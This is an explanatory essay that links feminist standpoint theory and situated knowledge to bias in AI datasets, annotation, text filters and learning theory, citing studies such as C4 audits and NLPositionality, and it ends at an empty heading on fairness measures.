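# Situated Knowledge and the Unavoidability of Bias: Deciding Which Biases in AI Systems to Fight

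## What situated knowledge means, and the different senses of bias

Situated knowledge is knowledge that reflects the knower's position and perspective. Feminist philosophers and historians of science developed the idea in the 1980s, partly to explain how biologists and social scientists who followed accepted methods had still produced sexist theories. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems learn from data that people collect, sort and label from their own positions. If all knowledge reflects a position, so does every dataset, and it is unclear what removing the bias from one would mean. Engineers use the term debiasing for changing data, a model or its outputs to bring them closer to a chosen reference standard, which is the population, label, rule or ideal against which they call something biased, and much of the dispute is about where that standard comes from.

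People in different situations can see the same thing differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of a lock, which a thief sees as an obstacle and its owner sees as security. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* borrows another example from the philosopher Terri Elliott, in which one person approaching a building sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp. Neither person is mistaken about the building. Different positions can also lead to conflicting beliefs, as when a patient takes his symptoms for a heart attack and his doctor diagnoses heartburn, and then at most one of them is right. Situated knowledge covers both kinds of case, but it does not extend to everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that feminist epistemologists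 do not claim that "2+2=4" is gendered.

### Haraway's essay

Most later writers on situated knowledge go back to *Situated Knowledges*, an essay by the historian of science Donna Haraway (1988). It addresses a dispute among feminists about objectivity, in which Haraway was drawn to both sides. One side had learnt from sociologists of science to treat every scientific claim as a move in a contest for power. Haraway had wanted to use this approach against hostile science, but it also undermines feminist claims, because if scientific truth is only rhetoric, feminists cannot say that their own account of the world is better than the one they attack. The other side held out for a feminist version of objectivity, drawing on Marxism or on empiricism, the view that knowledge rests on experience. Haraway wanted an account that admitted the historical origins of every knowledge claim, including her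 own, and still aimed to describe a real world faithfully.

Haraway's solution draws on how eyesight works. People often picture objective knowledge as a view from nowhere, one that depends on no particular perspective. Haraway calls the pretence of having such a view "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". Actual seeing depends on an eye or instrument that picks up some things and misses others. A dog has few cells for colour and a large part of its brain for smell, an insect has compound eyes, and a spy satellite has a camera. She also discusses the photographs of the outer planets in a National Geographic anniversary volume, which presented them as records of what is simply there, although technicians had reassembled them from digital signals and enhanced the colours. That does not make the photographs false, but anyone who wants to know what they show has to know something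 about the apparatus.

Haraway therefore writes, in the essay's best-known sentence, that "only partial perspective promises objective vision." She uses "objective" to mean accountable rather than impartial, so the sentence is not a contradiction. When a claim has a location, others can question its maker about where she stood and what instruments she used. A claim from nowhere is literally irresponsible, because nobody can call its maker to account. Claims should have locations because critics find mistakes more easily when they know how someone arrived at a result. But a location does not show that a claim is true, since a researcher can be entirely open about her position and still get the facts wrong.

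Haraway also rejects relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good, calling it the "perfect mirror twin" of the claim to see everything. Relativists claim to be everywhere equally, which amounts to having no location, and if all positions are equally good, nobody needs to defend their own. Haraway thinks people lower in a social order often see it better than people at the top, because they are more likely to have noticed the god trick, but she denies that their positions are "innocent". Seeing well from below takes skill, which being a woman or a labourer does not by itself provide, and critics may examine the resulting claims like any others.

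### Standpoint theory and its two theses

Haraway's remarks about seeing from below draw on standpoint theory, which goes back to Hegel, Marx and Georg Lukács. Hegel argued that the relation of master and slave is easier to understand from the slave's side, and Marx and Lukács argued similarly that capitalism is easier to understand from the industrial worker's side. In the 1970s and 1980s feminist scholars adapted the argument to gender. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock started from the work of raising children and caring for bodies. Whoever does that work for a household learns what everyone in it needs and can see where the arrangement fails them, while those it serves don't have to notice. The sociologist Dorothy Smith added that the better women do this work, the less it looks like work to the men it frees for abstract thought.

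Standpoint theory makes two claims, which Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, calls the situated knowledge thesis and the inversion thesis. The situated knowledge thesis is that social location systematically shapes and limits what people know. Wylie defines location structurally, by the material conditions of people's lives, their place in relations of power and work, and the concepts they have for making sense of these. The inversion thesis is that people disadvantaged by a social order may, in some respects, know more about it than those it favours. For example, a sociologist's uneducated informant may know things that the sociologist does not know, or has reasons not to want to know.

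Sandra Harding, a philosopher of science, was the most systematic defender of standpoint theory. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1993), she asserts that all attempts at knowledge are socially situated and that some social locations are better places to start than others. Philosophers call the problem of reconciling these two claims the bias paradox.

Disadvantage can sometimes give people knowledge that the dominant group lacks. One reason is that colonised people usually have to learn the coloniser's language and ways to survive, so they know both cultures, while colonisers can manage with only their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Māori in New Zealand, who learned English while the authorities discouraged the use of Māori. Another reason is that people who gain from an arrangement have less cause to ask whether it is fair.

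Neither reason supports a general claim that disadvantaged people know better. The uncontroversial version of the point is that people can know more about a particular subject because of their daily work, as car mechanics know more than drivers about what is wrong with a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standpoint theorist has to be similarly specific about which location has the advantage, over which subjects, compared with whom, what about the location produces it, and how a person gets access to it. The theorist also has to specify the kind of advantage, such as greater accuracy or a better grasp of what is fundamental. A home carer's experience might be very good evidence about how a benefits office treats claimants but no evidence about the office's budget.

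The theory's critics have often missed the difference between a social position, which people have whether or not they think about it, and a standpoint, which is a critical perspective that a group achieves by reflecting on its position. For Hartsock, achieving a standpoint takes political organising as well as thinking, because the wrongs of an economic system are not obvious even to those who suffer them. Patricia Hill Collins, a sociologist who writes about Black women's thought, helps to show why the position alone is not enough. She describes the stereotype of the Black domestic servant who is faithful, obedient and devoted to the white family that employs her. Images of this kind shape what everyone, including Black women, takes to be true about Black women, so a person can be well placed to see that a stereotype is false and still accept it.

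So people from outside a group can do some of this research. Harding often points out that Hegel was not a slave and Marx was not a factory worker. In her version, researchers draw their problems and questions from marginal lives, but the answers may lie elsewhere, often in the conduct of the people at the centre who make the policies. Smith's questions are of this type. Someone who starts from a manager's day is unlikely to ask why societies assign the care of bodies mainly to women, or how that affects the economy and the state.

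By the time Wylie wrote, defenders and critics agreed that standpoint theory must not assume that social groups have a fixed essence, so that all women think alike, or that people in a disadvantaged position know better simply because they are in it (automatic privilege). Wylie doubts that any serious standpoint theorist ever held either view, though she concedes that Hartsock's early use of psychoanalysis to explain differences between the sexes came close to the first. In her own modest version, whether a given position helps with a given question must be found out case by case, and gender may turn out not to matter. This makes the inversion thesis much easier to believe, but it also means that nobody can settle whose account of a particular matter to trust by citing the thesis alone.

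### Strong and weak objectivity

Scientists have procedures for removing the influence of a researcher's position on knowledge, but Harding argues that these procedures catch only some of what they should. When several laboratories repeat an experiment, differences in the researchers' values stand out against the results they have in common, and the community can correct for them, but repetition doesn't reveal an assumption that all the researchers share. However carefully it works, a scientific community that has shut out women and Black people, in a society with little public criticism of sexism and racism, is badly placed to notice sexist and racist assumptions in its own work.

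For example, researchers long described the evolution from ape to human as a heroic story driven by hunting, presumably by men. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence equally supported accounts centered on gathering and child care, or on language, which both sexes used. A second team measuring the same fossils would not have exposed the choice of story, because the assumption behind it entered earlier, when researchers decided what needed explaining. On the conventional view, scientific method governs how hypotheses are tested and places few constraints on where they come from.

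In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, Harding calls the ideal of a value-free science "weak objectivity". Her alternative, strong objectivity, requires inquirers to examine their own position and background beliefs as part of the inquiry. In the 1993 essay, she describes this as placing the knower on the same critical and causal plane as the thing known. A sociologist who explains the beliefs of the poor by their circumstances has to explain her own beliefs, and her profession's, in the same way. Harding thinks insiders cannot do this well alone, so she wants the research community to include people from excluded groups for scientific as well as moral reasons.

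Her second complaint is that the neutral ideal is too broad. It requires researchers to remove all social values, but she thinks some are harmless and others help. She maintains that values that advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs. Readers who doubt this historical claim will find the programme less attractive, but her first complaint does not depend on it.

Harding rejects a proposal that many scientists would make, which is to keep neutrality as the goal and treat starting from marginal lives as a better method of reaching it. She replies that this would suggest that research results can escape their time. She does not believe this even of feminist results, in which later generations will also find assumptions. It would also be odd to tell researchers to engage in politics in order to obtain findings free of politics. Harding is not a relativist, however.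 She regards some claims from the history of sexist science as plainly false, such as the claim that the womb wanders about the body when women take mathematics courses. She keeps the word "objectivity" because people need a way to talk about the gap between how they want the world to be and how it is.

Wylie distinguishes between an objective person, who is detached and has no stake in the question, and an objective claim, which fits the evidence, coheres with other knowledge and explains what it should. A person's detachment is neither necessary nor sufficient for their claims to be objective. Detachment sometimes helps, but sometimes the people with a stake in a question are the ones who check what everyone else has taken for granted.

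### Three senses of bias

"Bias" here means systematic deviation from a standard, and whether it is bad depends on the standard and the use. The word has at least three technical or semi-technical meanings, and people arguing about AI easily shift from one to another.

In statistics, bias is the difference between a method's average estimate and the true value, and it does not imply that anyone has been wronged. If θ is the true value of a quantity and E[θ̂] is the average of the estimates the method would give over many samples, the bias is E[θ̂] − θ. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning has a bias of two kilograms.

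In machine learning, inductive bias means the assumptions that let a system generalise beyond the examples it has seen. It need not involve any error.

The third meaning is moral. In their 1996 paper on bias in computer systems, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum reserved the word for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. On this definition, a random glitch that denies someone a loan is not bias because it isn't systematic, and consistently turning down people who have never repaid a debt is not bias if doing so is fair. Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias into three groups by source: preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions and practices; technical bias, which comes from the constraints of the technology; and emergent bias, which appears when people put a system to use. Current usage is looser. Abeba Birhane's entry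 on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science covers performance or outcomes that are prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate or otherwise disparate between individuals or groups. This fairly reflects how people now use the term, but it groups inaccuracy with injustice, and a system can have one without the other.

In an invented example, a company trains a model on payroll records to predict what applicants for a certain job currently earn. In the records, women in that job earn $45,000 on average and men earn $50,000 for the same work. The model predicts exactly those figures, so its statistical bias, measured against the records, is zero for both groups. The company then uses the predictions to set salary offers. Women are offered $5,000 less for equal work, which makes the system biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense. A second model predicts $50,000 for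 everyone. It is statistically biased because it overstates women's current pay by $5,000, but offers based on it treat the two groups alike. Both models also have an inductive bias, since they assume that new applicants will resemble the people in the records.

People who call the first model unbiased are judging it against actual pay, while those who call it biased are judging it against equal pay for equal work.

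### The argument in five steps

The argument below connects situated knowledge with debiasing. Its first three steps are premises, and the last two are supposed to follow from them.

1. People make data through choices. Someone decides what to measure, whom to include, which categories to use and what label each example gets. Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces different biases to different decisions of this kind: the coverage of groups, the labelling, the instruments. Cleaning the data involves choices too. Developers have used lists of forbidden words to filter out toxic text, and in doing so have thrown away text in which LGBTQI+ people discuss sexual health.

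2. The choices express positions. The term for this in the literature is positionality, the social and institutional position from which someone makes a judgment, a dataset or a model. Take research on poverty among women. Conservatives are more likely to study divorce as a cause, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and feminists are more likely to study women's exclusion from better-paid jobs. Both may be right about the causes they examine. A dataset that one group built would nonetheless have different columns from a dataset that the other built.

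3. No choice is neutral. This says more than the second step, because it rules out a careful person's finding an option that favours no position. Leaving the data as they are is itself a choice, in favour of whatever produced them. Even a threshold for accepting evidence reflects a view about which mistakes are worse: doctors sometimes stop a clinical trial early, on weaker statistical evidence than usual, when the results are dramatic and waiting would cost patients too much.

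4. So debiasing substitutes one position for another. The engineer who swaps the first salary model for the second has stopped measuring against what employers pay and started measuring against what she thinks they should pay. She may have excellent reasons. On this argument she has still not moved from a biased standard to a standard without a position behind it.

5. So the question is which biases to accept, and who decides. If no dataset or model is free of bias, "Is it biased?" always gets the answer yes. What remains to settle is whether a particular bias is acceptable for a particular use, and whether the judgment belongs to the engineers, the company that pays them, a public authority or the people whom the system will affect.

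## How the makers' position enters data

The claim that people make data through choices comes from the history and sociology of science. Lisa Gitelman titled her 2013 edited collection *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* because somebody has to decide what to record before there is anything to process. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star had made a related point about classification in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), using cases such as the international list of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. Any set of categories favours some points of view over others, and people stop noticing this once the categories are printed on forms.

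Following Haraway, Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Disembodied Machine Learning* that subjective choices enter work with language data at every step, from selecting the data to analysing the finished model, and that debiasing methods correct only a fraction of the resulting biases. They rely on examples and do not measure how much any one choice matters, but other researchers have measured the effects of some of these choices.

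### Cyc's common sense

The choices are easiest to see in a system whose builders typed in its knowledge by hand. Douglas Lenat founded the Cyc project in 1984 to give computers common sense. The expert systems of the time applied rules to facts about a narrow subject, such as medicine, and failed unpredictably on questions slightly outside it. Lenat hoped that an enormous store of everyday facts would fix this. His engineers entered the facts one at a time, including ones like the relationship between metres and kilometres. Another was that a driver in mid- or late-twentieth-century America is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. The engineers tagged this as "knowledge" rather than "belief" because they thought it uncontroversial.

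Alison Adam objected in her book *Artificial Knowing* (1998) that the engineers who built Cyc, most of them white, middle-class men, had presented what looked obvious to them as what everybody knows. A driver's chance of getting a ticket, for example, depends on sex, age, race and type of car. The engineers partly acknowledged the problem by naming the contents of their knowledge base "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) retells and extends Adam's argument.

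Adam shows that the statement seemed beyond dispute only to people with a certain experience of the police. Her criticism does not show that the statement was false, since it could be right on average and still mislead a particular driver. There is no similar criticism of the entry about metres and kilometres, although the same people typed it in.

Adam also criticised Soar, a problem-solving program whose designers had studied how young male students at the Carnegie Institute of Technology solved problems. The designers treated the identity of their subjects as irrelevant. That was a careless generalisation, but pointing it out does not show that other people would have solved the problems differently.

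### The question and the categories

One team built Cyc, whereas a modern dataset reflects choices by researchers, website owners, software authors and annotators, most of whom never meet.

Researchers often choose a question that suits the data they already have. Radford and Joseph (2020), in *Theory In, Theory Out*, discuss the prediction of American elections. Most races can be predicted from who already holds the seat alone. In competitive races, polls are the next best guide, but polling is expensive and covers only prominent contests. A researcher with a large collection of tweets might predict every race and score well, mainly because most races are easy to predict. A researcher who started with what political scientists don't know would collect evidence of opinion in close races without polls, which would produce a different dataset.

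Researchers also decide what counts as the thing they want to measure. They can measure partisanship by people's votes, their donations or what they tweet about. Radford and Joseph point out that Donald Trump supported public health care in his campaign and criticised the war in Iraq. Labelling people by their positions on issues might make him a moderate, while labelling them by the side they take in a dispute makes him a Republican. Radford and Joseph prefer the second method because of their theory of what partisanship is, and more data would not have settled the choice.

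Even categories that look purely technical can suit some people's speech better than others'. Part-of-speech tagging marks each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. The standard tags for English, from a collection of annotated text called the Penn Treebank, rest on a linguistic theory that recognises some word classes and not others. According to Waseem and colleagues, linguists typically base such theories on particular kinds of English, so the tags fit those kinds better than they fit slang or the dialects of other social groups. The fit gets worse when people use the tags for other languages. Waseem and colleagues call the theory "subjective", which conflates having a limited range with expressing somebody's values. A theory can have a limited range without expressing anybody's values, and linguists can extend it when they find the limit. Until they do, the software will work less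 well for people whose speech falls outside its range.

In their translation example, the English words "doctor" and "nurse" do not specify a gender, but the usual German nouns do. Translation systems have tended to produce *Arzt*, a male doctor, and *Krankenschwester*, a female nurse. Each translation is correct in some contexts, but most training and evaluation methods assume one right answer for each text, so the makers of a dataset have to choose it. If they accepted both forms, or kept enough context to tell which one was meant, a system would no longer score well just by guessing the stereotype.

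Guardrails are programs that check a language model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on the same 257,210 sentences from the web. Llama-Guard's fourteen categories of harm come from Meta's usage policy, and 68.6% of its "unsafe" verdicts fell under intellectual property or privacy. MD-Judge's categories come from an academic benchmark, and 75.1% of its verdicts fell under representation and toxicity. Neither list is clearly mistaken, since a company and a group of researchers have different concerns.

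### The sources and the instruments

Archivists have thought about these problems for longer than computer scientists have, and since the late nineteenth century they have increasingly treated describing a document as a form of interpretation. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (Havens, Terras and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Scottish archive's catalogue entry on Dr Susan Binnie Anderson (1898–1975). According to the entry, she found it difficult to keep her medical career going as a young married woman with two small children, and twice tried to return full-time "but this just wasn't to be". The entry contains no derogatory words, but an archivist who had asked what employers expected of married women, or how her husband's career went, could have written a very different entry about the same life. Havens and colleagues accept that some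 readers will find gender bias in the entry and others will not. Participants in their workshop with information and heritage professionals regarded bias as inevitable and dependent on context.

The makers of a language model take billions of web pages from an existing collection and set rules for what to keep, without writing descriptions of the pages. One of the best-studied results is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, built from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google trained T5, one of the larger language models of its time, on C4. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that the website contributing the most text was Google's patent search, and that some of this text was machine-translated from other languages. In a sample of pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. India, with tens of millions of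 English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria had 0.03%. These figures probably exaggerate the imbalance, because a page written in Lagos may be hosted on a server in Virginia.

Other sources would have given a different picture of the world. Dodge and colleagues counted the words with a positive or negative tone in paragraphs that mentioned Jewish or Arab people. Across C4, 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in the corpus's New York Times articles, and there was none in its Al Jazeera articles. The researchers did not train models on the separate sources, so they could not say how much of the gap a model would have learned from each.

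Software then measures the text, for instance to identify its language. Tools that identify English well in many collections do much worse on African American English in social media posts, according to research that Radford and Joseph cite. Researchers who use such a tool to discard foreign-language tweets also discard some English ones, so their conclusions about English speakers on Twitter leave out the people who wrote those tweets. The researchers may never find out, because the people who built and tested the tool made the relevant choice years earlier.

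### The labels

Annotators are people who label or rank examples used to train or test a model, usually for pay. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely the labels in two datasets matched the judgments of different demographic groups. The researchers took 300 entries from Social Chemistry, which records whether actions are socially acceptable, and 300 from Dynahate, which records whether statements are hate speech. On a research website, 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries then gave 16,299 new judgments of these entries. The researchers averaged each group's judgments of each entry and calculated the correlation (Pearson's r) between these averages and the original labels. An r of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

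For Social Chemistry, r was 0.76 among people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 among those from African and Islamic countries, and 0.45 among Latin Americans. For Dynahate, it was 0.69 among white participants and 0.56 among Black participants. The best-matching groups resembled the original annotators, who for Social Chemistry were largely white, college-educated American women.

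The Western pattern had exceptions. Participants from the countries that the study calls Confucian matched Social Chemistry almost as well as English speakers did (0.75), and White participants matched the scores of Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, less well than any other ethnic group. Group size also complicates the comparison. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 judgments of the 300 Social Chemistry entries, about 28 per entry, while Latin Americans supplied 281, fewer than one per entry. An average of 28 opinions is steadier than a single one, so the larger group would tend to match better even if the two groups thought alike. Group size can't be the whole explanation, since people from the Baltic countries reached 0.73 with only 140 judgments, but the exact differences between groups are less reliable than the general finding that groups differ. The researchers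 had also looked for entries likely to divide people.

Santy and colleagues concede that demographic groups are a crude stand-in for what people think. For the first study in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans about their beliefs directly and had them rate fifteen social media posts. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (r = −0.57), and those who thought hate speech harmful were more likely to (r = 0.53). The annotators' own race mattered far less. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 and white annotators 3.59. This should not surprise standpoint theorists, who deny that belonging to a group brings a particular view with it.

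The links were much weaker for posts in African American English. Annotators' racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with their ratings of racism, and Black and white annotators did not differ detectably in how offensive they found the posts. But a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, found that conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. So a company that hired different annotators could expect quite different labels for anti-Black posts, and perhaps only slightly different labels for posts in the dialect.

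People who use a dataset often cannot check who labelled it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that more than half did not report their annotators' demographics. The makers of 48 datasets settled disagreements between annotators by simple majority, and the makers of nine discarded the disputed examples. Other methods preserve the disagreement, but *Label from Somewhere* (2026) points out that researchers using them still mostly infer afterwards how an annotator's identity affected a judgment. Where demographics are reported, they vary widely. Across the eight datasets that *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares, the proportion of white annotators ranges from 20% to 69%.

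Recent evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) tested a procedure that prompts annotators to reason from lived experience. It made their labels more varied and more sensitive to harm, and references to lived experience increased most among people whom the researchers had not selected for relevant experience. The study was preliminary, comparing 60 people with 44 others on 30 invented examples, but it suggests that the instructions matter as well as the annotators. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 people about which action was preferable in various scenarios. Every demographic group was about equally likely overall to choose actions showing a given trait, although the groups could still have disagreed about particular scenarios. The Western pattern also may not hold for newer models.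 In *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), the groups of annotators that a model most resembled varied by model.

### The filters

Dataset makers discard much of the text they collect. C4's makers removed every page that contained any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was written to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions, where blocking a harmless word matters little. Dodge and colleagues found that the list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Only 31% of the removed pages belonged to groups that were largely sexual in content, and others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read a sample of these, they judged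 36% of the ones mentioning "gay" and 22% of the ones mentioning "lesbian" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to block, but the filter also removed a considerable amount of ordinary writing about gay people.

The dialect figures should be read with caution because Dodge and colleagues used software to identify the dialects. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English read texts from C4 that the same software had assigned to it. The readers found features of the dialect in 44.7% of the texts where the software was least sure, but in only 23.0% where it was most sure. Many of the texts without those features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The software had been trained on tweets and did badly on web pages, so the audit was affected by the same problem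 it was investigating.

Deas and colleagues went on to test sixteen automated filters and found that thirteen were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a model of good writing, which is odd because *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar collection tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. Evidently, knowing what text a filter's makers took as their model isn't enough to predict how the filter will treat a group's writing. The strictness of the filtering has a clearer effect. Software identified 0.18% of a lightly filtered collection as African American English, compared with 0.0009% of one whose makers kept only educational text.

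In 2026, Stranisci and colleagues tested the word list behind C4 alongside three other filters and the three guardrails. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. A different list, made up mainly of racial and misogynist slurs, flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often than others, because it lacked the relevant vocabulary. Since the sample contained only flagged sentences, these rates don't measure how often the filters would remove an ordinary mention of a transgender person.

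Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. This is not an error rate, because the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because they treated sex workers as commodities, but kept 22 others, some of them very similar advertisements, because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Whoever sets the filter has to choose between these harms. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found the same conflict when they tested filtering methods drawn from 55 technical reports on language models. The methods reduced harmful text but also left vulnerable groups more underrepresented. Without the filters, the data would have included more of those groups' writing and more abuse of them.

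### Where the claim is strong and where it is weak

Not every item of data carries a social standpoint. Feminist epistemologists make an exception for "2+2=4", and anyone entering the length of a kilometre into Cyc would have entered the same number.

A defender of the broader claim might reply that somebody still selected the item. To show that the item therefore reflects a social position, that person would have to show that people in other positions would have selected or recorded something different, and that the difference would have mattered. Suppose a weather service puts most of its thermometers in cities only because cities have electricity and roads. Its records will overstate the country's average temperature, but each reading may be correct, and a farmer and a banker would read the same figure from the same thermometer.

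The three native speakers of African American English who worked for Deas and colleagues provide a small test of this, because they answered several questions about the same kinds of text. Their agreement was measured by κ, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.75 on whether a text had identifiable features of the dialect and 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written it, but 0.19 on whether the text was appropriate for a language model to generate and −0.02 on whether it reinforced stereotypes. All three had also studied linguistics or computational linguistics, so even people with much in common can agree about what a text is and disagree about whether it is harmful.

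The claim is therefore strongest for labels that record an evaluation, such as toxic, acceptable or harmful. It is also strong for descriptions of people's lives, like the entry on Dr Anderson, and for large collections of text whose makers decide which groups' writing to leave out. It is weak for arithmetic, unit conversions and the readings of a working instrument.

Part-of-speech tags and language identification fall in between. Their makers' position affects which speakers the tools serve well, but other people can check the mistakes. If a tool labels a tweet in African American English as not English, the label is wrong by anyone's standard, and an engineer who fixes it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. The argument's fourth step, that debiasing only substitutes one position for another, does not apply to that repair.

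## Why a learning system must have some bias

Even if an engineer corrects every wrong label in a dataset, a system that learns from it needs assumptions that the data do not supply. Computer scientists have made this argument formally since 1980. A separate group of theorems, from 2016, concerns predictions about people. They show that a system that treats two groups equally by one common measure of fairness will usually treat them unequally by another. Writers on AI bias cite both results as proof that bias is unavoidable, although they concern different kinds of bias.

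### Mitchell's argument

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a program with no assumptions cannot classify anything it has not already seen. By "bias" he meant any reason, other than fit with the training examples, for preferring one generalisation to another. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example in which a program has to learn which kinds of oatmeal are tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds.

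Suppose the system has the answers for five kinds: the four that do not smell, and the hot, bright, smelly one. Of these, the three hot kinds were tasty and the two cold kinds were not. Three kinds remain, and since each could be tasty or not, there are 2³ = 8 ways to complete the list. All eight fit the five known answers. Each remaining kind is tasty in four of the eight and not tasty in the other four, so a vote among them always ties.

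The program needs another assumption to choose between rules that fit the known answers. If its designer assumes that a single feature determines whether oatmeal is tasty, only temperature fits those answers, and the program will predict that hot, dull, smelly oatmeal is tasty. Another designer might know that dull, smelly oatmeal has usually spoiled, and write a rule that hot bowls are tasty unless they are dull and smelly. That rule also fits the five known answers. The table lists the eight possibilities and the number of mistakes each rule would make.

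| Hot, dull, smelly | Cold, bright, smelly | Cold, dull, smelly | Mistakes by the temperature rule | Mistakes by the spoilage rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tasty | tasty | tasty | 2 | 3 |
| tasty | tasty | not | 1 | 2 |
| tasty | not | tasty | 1 | 2 |
| tasty | not | not | 0 | 1 |
| not | tasty | tasty | 3 | 2 |
| not | tasty | not | 2 | 1 |
| not | not | tasty | 2 | 1 |
| not | not | not | 1 | 0 |

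The assumptions need not be arbitrary. Mitchell's list of useful biases included knowledge of the subject, knowledge of where the training data came from, the intended use of the results and a preference for simplicity. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) points out that a choice between generalisations may be quite unbiased once such knowledge counts as evidence. For example, a designer who has smelled spoiled oatmeal has evidence against it. Mitchell's argument also does not imply that any bias is better than none. Whatever the truth about the three remaining bowls, one of the eight completions is wrong about all of them, and a program that chose it would arguably do worse than one that declined to answer.

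Statisticians make a different argument, that bias is sometimes worth having even when a method could avoid it. Leaving aside noise in the data, a method's average squared error equals the square of its bias plus its variance, which measures how much its estimates scatter from one sample to another. Suppose an unbiased method has a variance of 25, and a simpler method has a bias of 2 and a variance of 9. The simpler method's error is 4 + 9 = 13, about half the unbiased method's 25. As Waters and Honenberger note, the bias is worth accepting only because it comes with lower variance. A method with less of both would normally be the better choice.

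### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) goes further than Mitchell's argument by showing that every learning algorithm makes the same proportion of mistakes on examples outside its training data, averaged over all possible problems. In the table above, the temperature rule and the spoilage rule each make 12 mistakes in 24 predictions over the eight possibilities, as would a rule that predicted the opposite of the pattern in the known answers. Let L(A(S)) be the error of algorithm A, trained on examples S, on the cases outside S. If every way of labelling those cases is equally likely, then E[L(A(S))] = 1/2 for every A.

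The result depends on giving all problems equal weight. Under that assumption, the five known bowls carry no information about the other three, however regular the pattern looks. In 1995, critics of an earlier version of the theorem objected that this assumption describes a random universe in which learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all algorithms do equally badly. Real problems do not seem to come from such a universe.

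Wolpert answers that anyone who prefers an algorithm has to show that it does better on real problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the equal weighting and has not done so. Wolpert never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he concedes that it is hard to construct a problem on which scientists would do better by picking the algorithm that performed worst in tests.

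Even without any averaging, every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly on some problem where another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this weaker claim is the valid lesson of the theorem, and it is enough to show that no such algorithm suits every problem.

How much this matters depends on how varied real problems are. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the structure in data by the length of the shortest program that would produce them. Almost all possible data have no structure by this measure. At most one string of bits in 512 has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself. Yet the researchers could compress the labels of most of the real datasets they tried. They also rearranged tables of data, on airline delays for example, into pictures, and found that networks designed for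 images could learn from them. Language models favoured simple sequences of numbers even before any training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible system with a preference for simplicity can learn in many fields. Mitchell's argument still holds, because that preference is an inductive bias, but the results give good reason to think that engineers don't need a new bias for every problem.

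In many learning methods, the engineer supplies the bias separately from the data. Empirical risk minimisation, one of the most common, requires a list of candidate rules and selects the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Suppose the list has m rules and the n examples are independent draws from the same source as future cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a guarantee that the selected rule's error rate will on average be at most √(ln m / (2n)) above that of the best rule on the list. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this bound is less than two percentage points. So the method is well justified once the engineer has written the list, but the guarantee does not cover rules that the engineer left out.

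### The conflict between fairness measures

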